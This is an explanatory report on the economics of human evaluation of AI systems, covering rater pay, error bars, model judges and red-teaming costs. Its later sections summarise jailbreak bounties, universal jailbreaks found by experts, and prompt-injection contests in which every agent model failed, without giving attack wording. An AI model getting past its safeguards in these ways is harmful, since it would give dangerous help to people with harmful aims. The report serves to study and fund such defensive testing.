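# The Economics of Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of AI Systems

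## What people do in AI evaluation, and what an evaluation estimates

Human-in-the-loop evaluation tests AI systems using methods whose results depend on people. Some people judge a system's outputs, some try to make it misbehave, and others attempt the same tasks as the system for comparison. AI companies, government institutes, universities and independent evaluators all commission this work. Much of it concerns safety properties, which are features of a system's behaviour related to harm, such as how often it gives dangerous help or deceives users.

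The usual alternative is automated evaluation, in which a program or a second AI model grades the answers. Automated tests are increasingly central to how organisations compare models, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine national governments and the European Union. These tests can handle many results and apply the same standard to each model. The guide concentrates on them because they are likely to be among the first that new third-party evaluators run. It does not cover adversarial testing, expert assessment or studies of human users.

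People remain involved in AI evaluation partly because someone has to decide the right score before anyone can check a machine's scoring. They also find things that nobody thought to look for. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cites this second benefit for its ARIA programme, which combines ordinary model testing, adversarial testing and field tests with human users.

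### Five kinds of work

The simplest job is scoring, in which a rater reads an item (a prompt and the model's answer) and gives it a mark. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from HarmBench, a test of whether language models comply with harmful requests. It contains 596 items on subjects such as cybercrime and harassment, with answers from 24 models. Three people marked each answer on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0 for a refusal, for a total of 1,788 human judgements.

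Scoring takes more time when the item is long. An AI agent, a model that acts through software as well as answering questions, leaves a log of its steps that somebody has to read. In TwistDNA, an internal benchmark at the research organisation RAND, agents try to obtain a DNA sequence through a supplier's ordering interface. Their logs can run to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. One of three biologists with doctorates graded each log from 0 to 6. For *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three experienced engineers each compared 40 pairs of plans and programs for testing agents, with the agents' code and logs beside them. They took an average of 68 minutes a case, or about 45 hours per person. In the statistics, an item that takes 68 minutes to score counts as much as a one-line refusal.

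In red-teaming, people write inputs meant to make the system fail. In health care, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes testers who try to get past a model's safeguards with a single crafted prompt or by escalating gradually over several turns. They deliberately concentrate on high-risk topics, so their findings show that a failure can happen but are a poor guide to how often ordinary patients would encounter it. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) catalogues some exercises that relied on crowd workers and others that relied on domain experts or specialist attackers, with anywhere from fewer than 100 participants to 1,000 or more.

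Sometimes evaluators need to know how well people do the task themselves. Without this human baseline, it can be hard to tell whether a model's score is impressive. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret research experiments, recruited 24 people with experience directly related to the tasks and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field before starting. At least two experts then attempted each task with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the models, and the best human attempt became the baseline. This baseline is higher than the average expert's result would be, which matters when interpreting a claim that a model has beaten it.

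The fifth role is that of a participant in an uplift trial, an experiment that compares people who have AI help with people who have none or who have less capable AI. For example, researchers could test whether a chatbot makes amateurs better at a laboratory procedure. They would randomly assign volunteers to use either the chatbot or ordinary internet search, and compare how many in each group finished the procedure correctly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines the method as a randomised trial "measuring the causal effect of AI access or use on a given outcome". It also documents how loosely the field uses the word "uplift". RAND researchers apply it to any gain in human performance from AI, and the UK's AI Safety Institute has used it for help to people with harmful aims. OpenAI has occasionally used it for improvements between versions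 of a model, which, unlike the other two uses, does not involve human participants.

### Evaluation money and training money

Many of the same people also produce data for training AI models, and the market for training data is far larger. The work can be identical. A lawyer's grade of a chatbot's answer is training data if the developer uses it to adjust the model, and part of an evaluation if the developer uses it only to find out how good the model is.

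Rough estimates from investors and industry insiders put AI companies' spending on training data at more than $10 billion in 2025, according to The Verge's *Feeding the machine*, which found no good statistics on the subject. Mercor, a start-up that recruits professionals for this work, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Evaluation datasets can cost far less. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026), which tests how well AI models assess AI-generated images, spent about $15,000 on annotation by 15 experts for its dataset. Mercor pays its contractors more than 260 times that amount each day.

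Published figures often combine spending on evaluation with spending on training data. In *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, Hornstein and Weinberg put the annualised "AI training" revenue of Handshake, a competitor of Mercor, at nearly $1 billion, and describe the work behind such sales as experts grading the answers that models generate. *Feeding the machine* reports that Scale AI, another supplier, sells evaluations partly in the hope that customers who see where a model is weak will buy training data to fix it. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor's gross revenue reached $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots. Totals like these don't show how much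 was spent on evaluation, so the bills for individual evaluations are much better evidence of what testing costs.

### Labels and judges

An evaluation turns human work into a number, and that number depends on which scores the evaluator treats as correct. Such a score is called a ground-truth label. It usually comes from a qualified person, or from several people whose scores the evaluator combines. Dev and colleagues added the three marks for each HarmBench answer, which gave a scale from 0 to 3 with partial compliance in the middle. For BioTAQ, a test of specialist biology knowledge, they averaged the grades of three experts.

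Such rules are conventions, and "ground truth" is too strong a term for them. Dev and colleagues themselves caution that human graders make errors. Graders can also honestly disagree without anyone making an error. Korn and Welty (2026) point out in *Building better AI benchmarks* that keeping only the most popular label discards the spread of opinion behind it. Two online comments can both be labeled "not toxic" even if raters were nearly unanimous about one and split over the other.

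A model judge is a language model that scores another model's outputs in place of a person. Model judges are attractive because they cost less than people. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) gives a scenario in which a developer needs 10,000 judgements. Human judgements at $5 each would cost $50,000, while machine judgements at a cent or less each would cost at most $100. But model judges tend to favour their own outputs, and their scores can depend on the order in which answers appear. In specialised fields, their scores have sometimes matched experts' scores poorly. Most of the practitioners who compared human and model judgement in interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) still considered human judgement more trustworthy.

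### Sampling error and its price

A model that fails on 100 of 1,000 test prompts has a 10% failure rate on those prompts, but its failure rate on other prompts may differ. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes performance on a test's fixed set of questions from performance across the wider universe of similar questions, and warns that evaluators often don't make clear which they are reporting. Safety claims are nearly always about the wider universe, because users will type prompts that weren't in the test.

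Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the step from one to the other by treating the test questions as a random draw from a very large unseen population of questions. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score. The resulting uncertainty is sampling error, and for a simple failure rate it has a short formula. Score each item 1 if the model fails and 0 if it does not. If the true failure rate is p, a single score has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides that variance by n, and the square root gives the standard error:

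SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With enough items, the estimate lands within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, which is why evaluators report the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as a 95% confidence interval. Turned around, the formula gives the number of labels needed for a chosen margin d:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

If a model fails 10% of the time, an evaluator who wants to estimate that rate to within 2 percentage points needs 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or about 864, labels. At $5 each, these cost $4,320. Estimating the rate to within 1 point takes about 3,457 labels, which cost about $17,300. The $5 price is illustrative, and real prices vary widely with the rater's expertise and the length of the item.

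| Margin at 95% confidence | Labels needed | Cost at $5 a label |
|---|---|---|
| ±4 points | 216 | $1,080 |
| ±2 points | 864 | $4,320 |
| ±1 point | 3,457 | $17,300 |
| ±0.5 points | 13,830 | $69,100 |

Halving the margin of error quadruples the labeling cost, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n, the number of labels. Early labels therefore add more precision per dollar than later ones. Going from 216 to 864 labels costs about $3,200 and turns a vague estimate into a usable one, while the last halving in the table costs more than $50,000 and may not change any decision.

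The evaluator has to guess p before buying the labels. The cautious guess is 50%, where p(1 − p) is largest, and it raises the number of labels needed for a 2-point margin from 864 to 2,401.

Expert tests are often much smaller. BioTAQ, for example, has 48 questions. At that size, a measured failure rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 2% or as high as 18%. Even that margin may be too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the standard formula suits tests with thousands of examples but estimates uncertainty poorly below a few hundred. The usual error bars are therefore least reliable for the tests that need the most expensive raters.

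### Bias

More labels reduce sampling error but not bias, which is a systematic gap between what a method estimates and the true value. Suppose a model judge misses one in five failures and never raises a false alarm. If the true failure rate is 10%, the judge will on average report 8%. Running it on 100,000 items at a cent each costs $1,000, and the formula gives a margin of less than 0.2 points. The resulting interval, about 7.8% to 8.2%, is narrow but does not contain the true rate. The 864 human labels cost four times as much and give a wider interval, typically about 8% to 12%, which usually contains the true rate, provided the labels are sound. Human raters can be biased too, for example when ambiguous instructions lead all of them to pass the same kind of bad answer, and hiring more raters under those instructions would not help.

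An evaluator with $1,000 must therefore choose between 200 human labels, with a margin of about 4 points, and a much larger number of machine scores with an unknown bias. Statistical methods can partly resolve this problem by using a few human labels to correct the machine scores. One of the two central questions in the economics of evaluation is whether a result reached that way supports the same claim as one based entirely on human labels. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify how large the sample must be or what an evaluator may claim when agreement is only moderate.

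Limited budgets also leave some properties unmeasured. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) gives cost as one reason why tests of models working alone dominate the field, because getting ethics approval and then recruiting and measuring people is far slower and more expensive than running a fixed set of questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automation can also push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score, and lead them to accept a proxy for the property they wanted to measure. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure, and neither the standard error nor a check on the judge's accuracy will reveal it. For example, a developer might know to within half a percentage point how often a model refuses openly harmful requests, but have no measurement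 of whether it deceives the people who rely on it over a week of work.

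## What one human judgement costs

The examples above use a round figure of $5 per label. In practice, a crowd worker's judgement of a short answer can cost less than $2, and a specialist's judgement of a long piece of work can cost more than $100. The cost depends mostly on how long the judgement takes and who has to make it. An evaluator who budgets only for hourly pay can underestimate the total by more than half, because platform fees, discarded work and set-up add to it.

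### From hourly pay to a usable label

If a rater earns w dollars an hour and needs h hours for each judgement, the pay for one judgement is w × h. The platform that recruits and pays the rater adds a fee equal to a fraction f of that pay, so the evaluator spends w × h × (1 + f) on each judgement.

Some of the finished work will be unusable because the rater rushed, misread the instructions or failed a planted question with a known answer. If a share q of judgements survives these checks, the evaluator has to buy 1/q judgements for each one it keeps. There are also fixed costs F, for recruiting raters, writing guidelines, training people and reviewing their work, which the evaluator spreads over n usable judgements. Altogether:

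cost per usable judgement = w × h × (1 + f) / q + F / n

Prolific, a British platform that recruits people for academic studies and AI work, publishes prices that fill in part of the formula. Its page *What is your pricing?* recommends paying participants at least $12 an hour and lists a fee of 42.857% of that pay for companies (30% of the total bill) or 33.3% for universities and non-profits. Prolific also sells access to specialists, and Zauhy's *Introducing Domain Experts* (2025) recommended starting rates of $100 an hour for health professionals.

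The table below shows the cost, at those rates, of the 864 labels needed to measure a 10% failure rate to within 2 percentage points. The times, the share of work discarded (10%) and the fixed costs ($1,000 for the crowd project and $5,000 for the medical one) are assumptions.

| Step | Crowd rater | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour | $12 | $100 |
| Time per judgement | 2 minutes | 15 minutes |
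| Pay per judgement | $0.40 | $25.00 |
| With platform fee | $0.57 | $35.71 |
| After discarding 10% | $0.63 | $39.68 |
| Share of fixed costs | $1.16 | $5.79 |
| Cost per usable judgement | $1.79 | $45.47 |
| Cost of 864 judgements | $1,550 | $39,300 |

A biologist or programmer paid $50 an hour, the rate Zauhy recommended for those fields, would cost about $26 per judgement if the other assumptions were the same as for the physician.

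Set-up makes up almost two-thirds of the crowd project's cost, so raising pay by half, to $18 an hour, would increase the total by only 18%. Physicians' time makes up most of the medical project's cost, so doubling the reading time to 30 minutes would nearly double the total. Fixed costs matter more when an expert test is small. With 48 questions and one physician's judgement on each, the same $5,000 in fixed costs adds $104 to every label, far more than the physician's pay.

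The work counted in the share q depends on what the platform charges for. Prolific does not bill for people who withdraw or run out of time, so q should count only completed work that the evaluator pays for and then discards.

### What raters earn

Amazon Mechanical Turk, the best-known marketplace in the cheapest tier of the market, "permanently closed on September 30, 2026", according to its *Pricing* page. Employers used it to post small tasks, such as surveys and image labels, for a large pool of approved workers. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* reports that the service paid people a few cents at a time and that Amazon gave no reason for the closure beyond an internal assessment. Mechanical Turk opened in 2005 and once had more than 500,000 registered workers, according to *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still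 Here* by Kauffman (2026), who worked there full-time.

Amazon Mechanical Turk charged a fee of 20% of a worker's pay, plus another 20% when ten or more people did the same task. The minimum fee was one cent, which was 50% of the pay for a two-cent task. These prices are too old to use in budgeting a new evaluation, but they still shape what people expect to pay because so much early research on crowd labels used the service.

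Paid research panels such as Prolific cost more. Prolific's minimum rate is $8 an hour, two-thirds of its recommended rate. Its recommended rates for specialists range from $30 to $100 an hour. Experts now make up 30% of its participants, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

Companies that recruit professionals for AI developers pay the most. Mercor says it pays an average of more than $95 an hour, and Sacra, an investment research firm, cites an earlier company figure of more than $85. Most of this work produces training data, but some listings are clearly for evaluation. AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert* reproduces a Mercor advertisement offering $80 to $90 an hour to design and review tests of AI models on mineral exploration data, which suggests that experts earn roughly the same for evaluation as for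 training work.

Headlines favour the top of the pay range. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing pay some professionals hundreds of dollars an hour. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives a broader picture, using 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate collected on December 4, 2026. Among law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, the median was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at another platform, Volga Partners. For medicine and nursing roles in all countries, the medians ranged from $37 at Invisible to $180 at Handshake AI.

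Those gaps overstate how much an evaluator could save by shopping around. The categories are broad, so a platform that recruits surgeons will look expensive beside one that recruits nurses, and advertised rates may differ from what people earn. Still, a 4.35-fold gap between the best- and worst-paying platforms in the typical kind of work is hard to explain by job titles alone. "Expert labels" in an evaluation report could mean work paid at $30 an hour or $300 an hour, so readers should want to know the rate.

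| Rater | Pay per hour | Pay for 15 minutes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel member, minimum | $8 | $2.00 | Prolific |
| Panel member, recommended | $12 | $3.00 | Prolific |
| Language specialist | from $30 | $7.50 | Zauhy |
| Scientist or programmer | from $50 | $12.50 | Zauhy |
| Average Mercor contractor | over $95 | $23.75 | Mercor |
| Health professional | from $100 | $25.00 | Zauhy |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | $42.50 | PYMNTS |
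| Surge AI median in law, medicine and finance | $300 | $75.00 | AITraining.jobs |
| Civil rights attorney | up to $400 | $100.00 | PYMNTS |

Professional recruiters do not usually publish a fee like Prolific's, so the markup has to be worked out from their accounts. Sacra estimates that contractors receive 60% to 70% of Mercor's gross revenue, which implies a markup of 43% to 67% on their pay. In May, Mercor (2026) reported paying out $2 million a day, which would have cost its clients $2.9 million to $3.3 million on Sacra's estimate.

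### Why better models cost more to judge

Expert rates have risen for two years, but the time each judgement takes has a larger effect on its price. A crowd rater who spends 2 minutes on a short answer at $12 an hour earns 40 cents. The engineers who compared two plans for testing an AI agent needed an average of 68 minutes. At Mercor's average rate, one such comparison would cost about $108 in pay, roughly 270 times as much as the crowd rater's judgement. Higher hourly pay accounts for a factor of 8 and the longer task for a factor of 34.

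Better models raise both the time a judgement takes and the hourly rate of the person making it. They take on longer work, so there is more to read, and their mistakes are harder to spot, so fewer people are qualified to read it. In *GPQA*, Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) gave 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry to specialists in the relevant field and to highly skilled people from other fields. The specialists averaged 65%. The others averaged only 34%, where guessing would give 25%, even though they had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes on a typical question. Half an hour of their time at $50 an hour would cost $25 for an answer little better than a guess, and higher pay or more time would not make up for the missing expertise.

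*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of AI on professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a spreadsheet, into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's output with a human expert's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI published results for 220 of the tasks, with three outputs per model on each task and three graders per output.

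That makes 1,980 comparisons for each model. At $95 an hour, the graders' pay would come to at least $188,000 per model, or about $1.3 million for the study's seven models, before any fees. The actual cost may have been lower, because graders could rank more than two pieces of work at once. For comparison, the 864 crowd labels in the table above cost $1,550.

Set-up was expensive too. OpenAI required candidates to have at least four years' professional experience and to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Each task in the full set then went through an average of five human reviews, about 6,600 in all, before anyone used it to test a model. Even then, two expert graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues list cost among the test's limitations and offer an automated grader as a cheaper option, though they do not consider it a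 full substitute for experts.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected very hard academic questions by offering prizes from a $500,000 pool, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That averages $200 for each of the 2,500 questions in the final version, although most contributors received no money, only the offer of co-authorship. People made more than 70,000 attempts at writing a question. Only about 13,000 were too hard for the AI models used to screen them, and human reviewers then cut these down to the final set, so fewer than 4% of attempts survived. A stronger screening model would have rejected more, so the cost of each surviving question rises as AI improves, even if hourly rates stay the same.

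HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, incurs most of its human cost during set-up. Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 262 physicians help write 48,562 marking criteria for 5,000 conversations, and a model applies these criteria to each new system's answers. The physicians' work costs the same whether developers test one model or a hundred, so it is good value as long as the test remains useful.

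Many tests soon stop being useful. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 a cheap OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored about 75% on GPQA Diamond, a selected part of GPQA. When the cheapest models do that well on a test, it can do little to distinguish the best ones. GDPval should last longer because graders compare pieces of work directly, and there is no maximum score. In 2025 the best model on GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert on 47.6% of tasks. If models come to win nearly every comparison with people, evaluators can compare models with one another, but they would have to pay for new expert judgements each time, whereas GPQA's answer key costs nothing to reuse.

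### Raters who secretly use AI

Crowd workers paid for their own judgement may use a language model instead. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that 33% to 46% of workers used one when summarising medical abstracts on Mechanical Turk. In a follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues put the figure at around 30% when workers had no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use language models and making the models less convenient to use, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half.

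Both estimates are old for this field, and both concern writing, where a chatbot saves a lot of effort and leaves traces in the text. A rater who only clicks a number from 0 to 3 gains less from using a chatbot on a short item, but produces no text that could reveal it. When the item is a log of tens of thousands of words, the temptation must be considerable. It would be unwise to assume the rate is lower in 2026 than it was in 2023.

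If the evaluator could detect every AI-generated label, the only harm would be the added expense. Discarding 30% of the labels means buying about 1.43 judgements for each one kept. Undetected AI use is worse because it corrupts the labels used to check the model judge. Suppose a model judge agrees with people on 80% of items, and 30% of the "human" labels come from a chatbot that always gives the same answer as the judge. The measured agreement rate would be 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 100% = 86%. Halving the undetected AI use would lower it to 83%, which is still too high. Real chatbots will not match the judge on every item, so the inflation should usually be smaller, but buying more labels from the same people would not remove it.

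Prevention costs vary. Disabling copy and paste costs almost nothing, but anyone with a phone can get round it, and it can have side effects. In the follow-up study, workers asked not to use AI wrote summaries with less of the essential information. Identity and skill checks cost more. According to Zauhy, Prolific asks health professionals for licence documents and a clinical assessment, and sets programmers real coding problems. These checks establish that a rater could do the work unaided, but not that they did. Supervised sessions come closer to establishing that, but one supervisor for every four raters, at the same pay, would add a quarter to the wage bill, and the evaluator would lose some of the flexibility that makes remote work cheap.

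The problem gets harder when AI help is legitimate. An engineer who asks a chatbot to summarise a long log before grading it may finish in half the time and catch more errors. The evaluator has then bought a joint judgement by a person and a machine, which may be fine for many purposes. But it is a poor check on a model judge that makes the same mistakes as the chatbot, so the evaluator should at least know that the engineer used one.

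### Low pay and its effects on labels

High hourly rates do not necessarily mean high incomes. Mercor now pays out $4 million a day at an average of $95 an hour, which buys about 42,000 hours of work. Shared among the roughly 30,000 contractors who are active in a typical week, that is less than an hour and a half each per day. Many presumably have other jobs and want no more than that, but an expert who depended on this work would find the market much less attractive than the hourly rate suggests.

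People at the bottom of the market have fewer alternatives. Kauffman turned to Mechanical Turk in 2015 after an illness that required working from home, and describes a workforce that included caregivers, single parents and people with disabilities. A few institutions followed fair-pay guidelines, but the work was typically underpaid. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists low wages, time spent waiting for work, unpaid training and time pressure among the problems of US data workers. Unpaid time can make a decent advertised rate misleading. Someone who is paid $12 an hour for four hours, but also spends an unpaid hour training and waiting, earns $9.60 an hour.

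Underpayment can also happen by accident, because evaluators usually pay per item and have to guess how long each will take. Prolific calculates the hourly rate from the median time people took. An evaluator who pays 40 cents for an item and expects it to take 2 minutes is planning to pay $12 an hour. If the median turns out to be 3 minutes, the rate falls to $8, the lowest Prolific allows, and a careful rater who takes 4 minutes earns $6 an hour. Paying per item also rewards raters for skimming answers that the evaluation needs them to read carefully.

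Prolific cites a study of Mechanical Turk workers in which fair pay and realistic completion times had a large effect on data quality. Prolific has a financial interest in that conclusion because its fee is a percentage of pay, but the incentive described above still makes the conclusion plausible.

The formula can be used to test whether higher pay covers its own cost. Going from $8 to $12 an hour raises the labour cost by half. Leaving fixed costs aside, the evaluator breaks even only if the share of usable judgements also rises by half, say from 60% to 90%. That is a large improvement, so cheap labour will often look efficient on this measure. But the measure counts only the bad labels that someone catches. Careless labels that pass the checks can bias the final estimate, and saving a few hundred dollars on an $8 rater would be a poor reason to misreport a safety property. There is also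 an argument that people who do skilled and sometimes distressing work should earn a decent wage, whatever the effect on the labels.

### Human and machine prices

Human judgement has become more expensive, while the price of machine work has fallen sharply. Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that this cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

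If a machine judgement costs one cent today, the physician's judgement in the worked example costs about 4,500 times as much. If Epoch AI's trend continued for another year and the physician's price stayed the same, the ratio would be about 59,000. Mercor's rising average suggests that human prices are not falling to match.

This trend may not apply to model judges, for two reasons. Epoch AI's benchmarks have answers that a program can check, and a model that answers science questions cheaply may still be bad at deciding whether a reply to a distressed user was safe. The trend is also for a fixed level of performance, whereas evaluators need better judges as the systems they test improve. An evaluator who always uses the newest and strongest model to read ever longer logs may see little or no fall in costs.

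Even where the trend applies, it will save evaluators less than it seems to. An evaluation might use 10,000 machine judgements at a cent each, or $100 in total, and 200 physician labels to check them. On the earlier assumptions, the physician labels would cost about $12,900, including $5,000 for set-up. A 13-fold fall in the machine's price would save $92, less than 1% of the total. A machine judge accurate enough to need only 150 physician labels would save almost $2,000.

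## What human red-teaming buys

A red-teaming budget pays for attempts to make a system misbehave. The evaluator cannot know in advance how many attempts will succeed, or how many of the successes will reveal anything new, whereas a labelling budget buys a predictable number of judgements.

### Attempts, successes and weaknesses

An attempt is one try at making the system misbehave, and it succeeds if the system does. A distinct weakness is an underlying flaw that may account for thousands of successful attempts. Developers mostly need to know about distinct weaknesses, because those are what they can fix. These weaknesses are also the hardest to count, since someone has to decide when two attacks exploit the same flaw.

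The counts can differ enormously. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest run by the AI security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. The researchers sorted the attempts into 27 strategies and found five groups of near-identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios.

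| What is counted | Number | Prize money for each |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 271,588 | $0.15 |
| Successful attempts | 8,648 | $4.63 |
| Strategies | 27 | $1,481 |
| Groups of widely effective attacks | 5 | $8,000 |

These figures leave out Gray Swan's own spending on staff and computing. They also depend on how finely the researchers divided the attacks. Their software first produced nearly 1,000 clusters of strategies, which works out to about $40 per cluster. A model and then the researchers condensed the list to 27.

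The contest's success rate depends on whether attempts or submissions are counted. It was 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks that participants submitted for scoring, because they could try an attack several times before submitting it.

### Why new weaknesses get more expensive

Suppose a model has 30 weaknesses, of which 10 are easy to find, 10 are moderately hard and 10 are very hard. Each attempt costs $5. It has a 1% chance of hitting any particular easy weakness, a 0.1% chance for a moderate one and a 0.01% chance for a hard one. The chance that n attempts all miss a weakness with probability p is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected number of distinct weaknesses found is:

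D(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

| Attempts | Cost | Successful attempts | New weaknesses | Cost per new weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | $500 | 11 | 7.4 | $68 |
| Next 900 | $4,500 | 100 | 9.9 | $455 |
| Next 9,000 | $45,000 | 999 | 9.0 | $4,974 |

The cost per attempt is constant, and the cost per success stays at about $45. But a new weakness costs 70 times as much to find in the last row as in the first, because most of the later successes repeat earlier ones. After $50,000 of testing, between three and four of the hard weaknesses would typically remain. A report that gave only attempts and successes would omit both the rising cost of finding new weaknesses and the number still unfound.

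In the Gray Swan contest, successes also rose roughly in proportion to attempts. Participants may have kept finding new flaws or kept reusing old ones. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that some of the faster increases came after someone found an effective strategy and reused it.

Unlike the testers in the example, who choose their attempts at random, real testers learn from failures, which should make new weaknesses cheaper to find. But testers paid per success also have a reason to repeat what works. Talent is unevenly spread too. Four of the five groups of widely effective attacks each came from a single participant, so much of the value of a large contest may come from the chance of attracting a few such people.

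### Four ways of paying

An evaluator who pays for time bears the risk that testers find nothing. Bounties and prizes shift that risk to the testers.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's early red-teaming, which relied on 324 crowd workers. Most came through Mechanical Turk and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, which was meant to at least match California's minimum wage, then $15 an hour. A small group from Upwork earned $20 an hour. The workers made 38,961 attempts, which would have cost about $58,000 to $74,000 at the Mechanical Turk rate. They considered about 35% of their attempts successful, which works out to roughly $4 to $5 per success.

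The value of those successes was uncertain. When reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement on which attempts had succeeded was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect, or 0.49 with scores reduced to success or failure. About 50 workers produced 80% of the attempts, and some workers filled in the same template repeatedly, which made sense because they were paid per conversation. Anthropic staff testing informally also found a type of successful attack that was missing from the dataset.

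Specialists cost more per hour but can need very few hours. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes tests in which experts looked for universal jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in two leading systems released six months apart. The experts broke the first system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. At Mercor's average rate of $95 an hour, that time would cost about $16 and $665. The true cost is probably higher, because few people have this skill and the figures leave out the years they spent acquiring it.

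Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find, to test its constitutional classifiers. These filters check a model's inputs and outputs against written rules. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to extract answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered each up to $15,000 depending on how much they achieved. Of those invited, 183 actively took part, according to Anthropic's own summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and report that none found a universal jailbreak.

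At $95 an hour, 4,720 hours of work would have cost about $448,000. A bounty can buy that effort for far less because unsuccessful testers are paid little or nothing, but the evaluator gives up control over who does the work and how hard they try.

The fourth arrangement is a contest with a fixed prize pool. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that Gray Swan ran with AISI in March and April 2025, covering 22 models and 44 scenarios. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts for $171,800 in prizes, or less than 10 cents an attempt. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, at about $2.77 each, and every model failed in every scenario. The organisers selected 4,700 of the attacks for a reusable test, so the prize pool comes to about $37 per selected attack.

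| Payment | People | Effort | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly per set of conversations (Ganguli and colleagues) | 324 | 38,961 attempts | About $58,000–$74,000 | About 13,600 self-rated successes |
| Expert time (AISI) | Specialists | 10 minutes and over 7 hours | About $16 and $665 at $95 an hour | A universal jailbreak in each of two systems |
| Bounty (Sharma and colleagues) | 183 active | About 4,720 hours | Up to $15,000 offered | No universal jailbreak |
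| Contest (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*) | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million attempts | $171,800 in prizes | Over 62,000 successes |

Ranking the four by cost per success would be misleading because a crowd worker could succeed by getting one offensive reply, while AISI's experts had to find an attack that worked on many kinds of dangerous request.

Prize rules also influence what people find. The 2025 contest gave some prizes for the number of successful attacks, which encourages repetition, and others for speed or for being the first to break a model. Once organisers fix the prize pool, more attempts don't increase the prize money, though someone still has to pay for computing and judging.

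Contests may be getting more expensive. In October 2026, Gray Swan opened its largest yet, with $300,000 in prizes. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the top performer on the company's original platform was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at fooling chatbots. Attacking AI agents takes much more technical expertise, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. He still thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience.

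### What automation replaces

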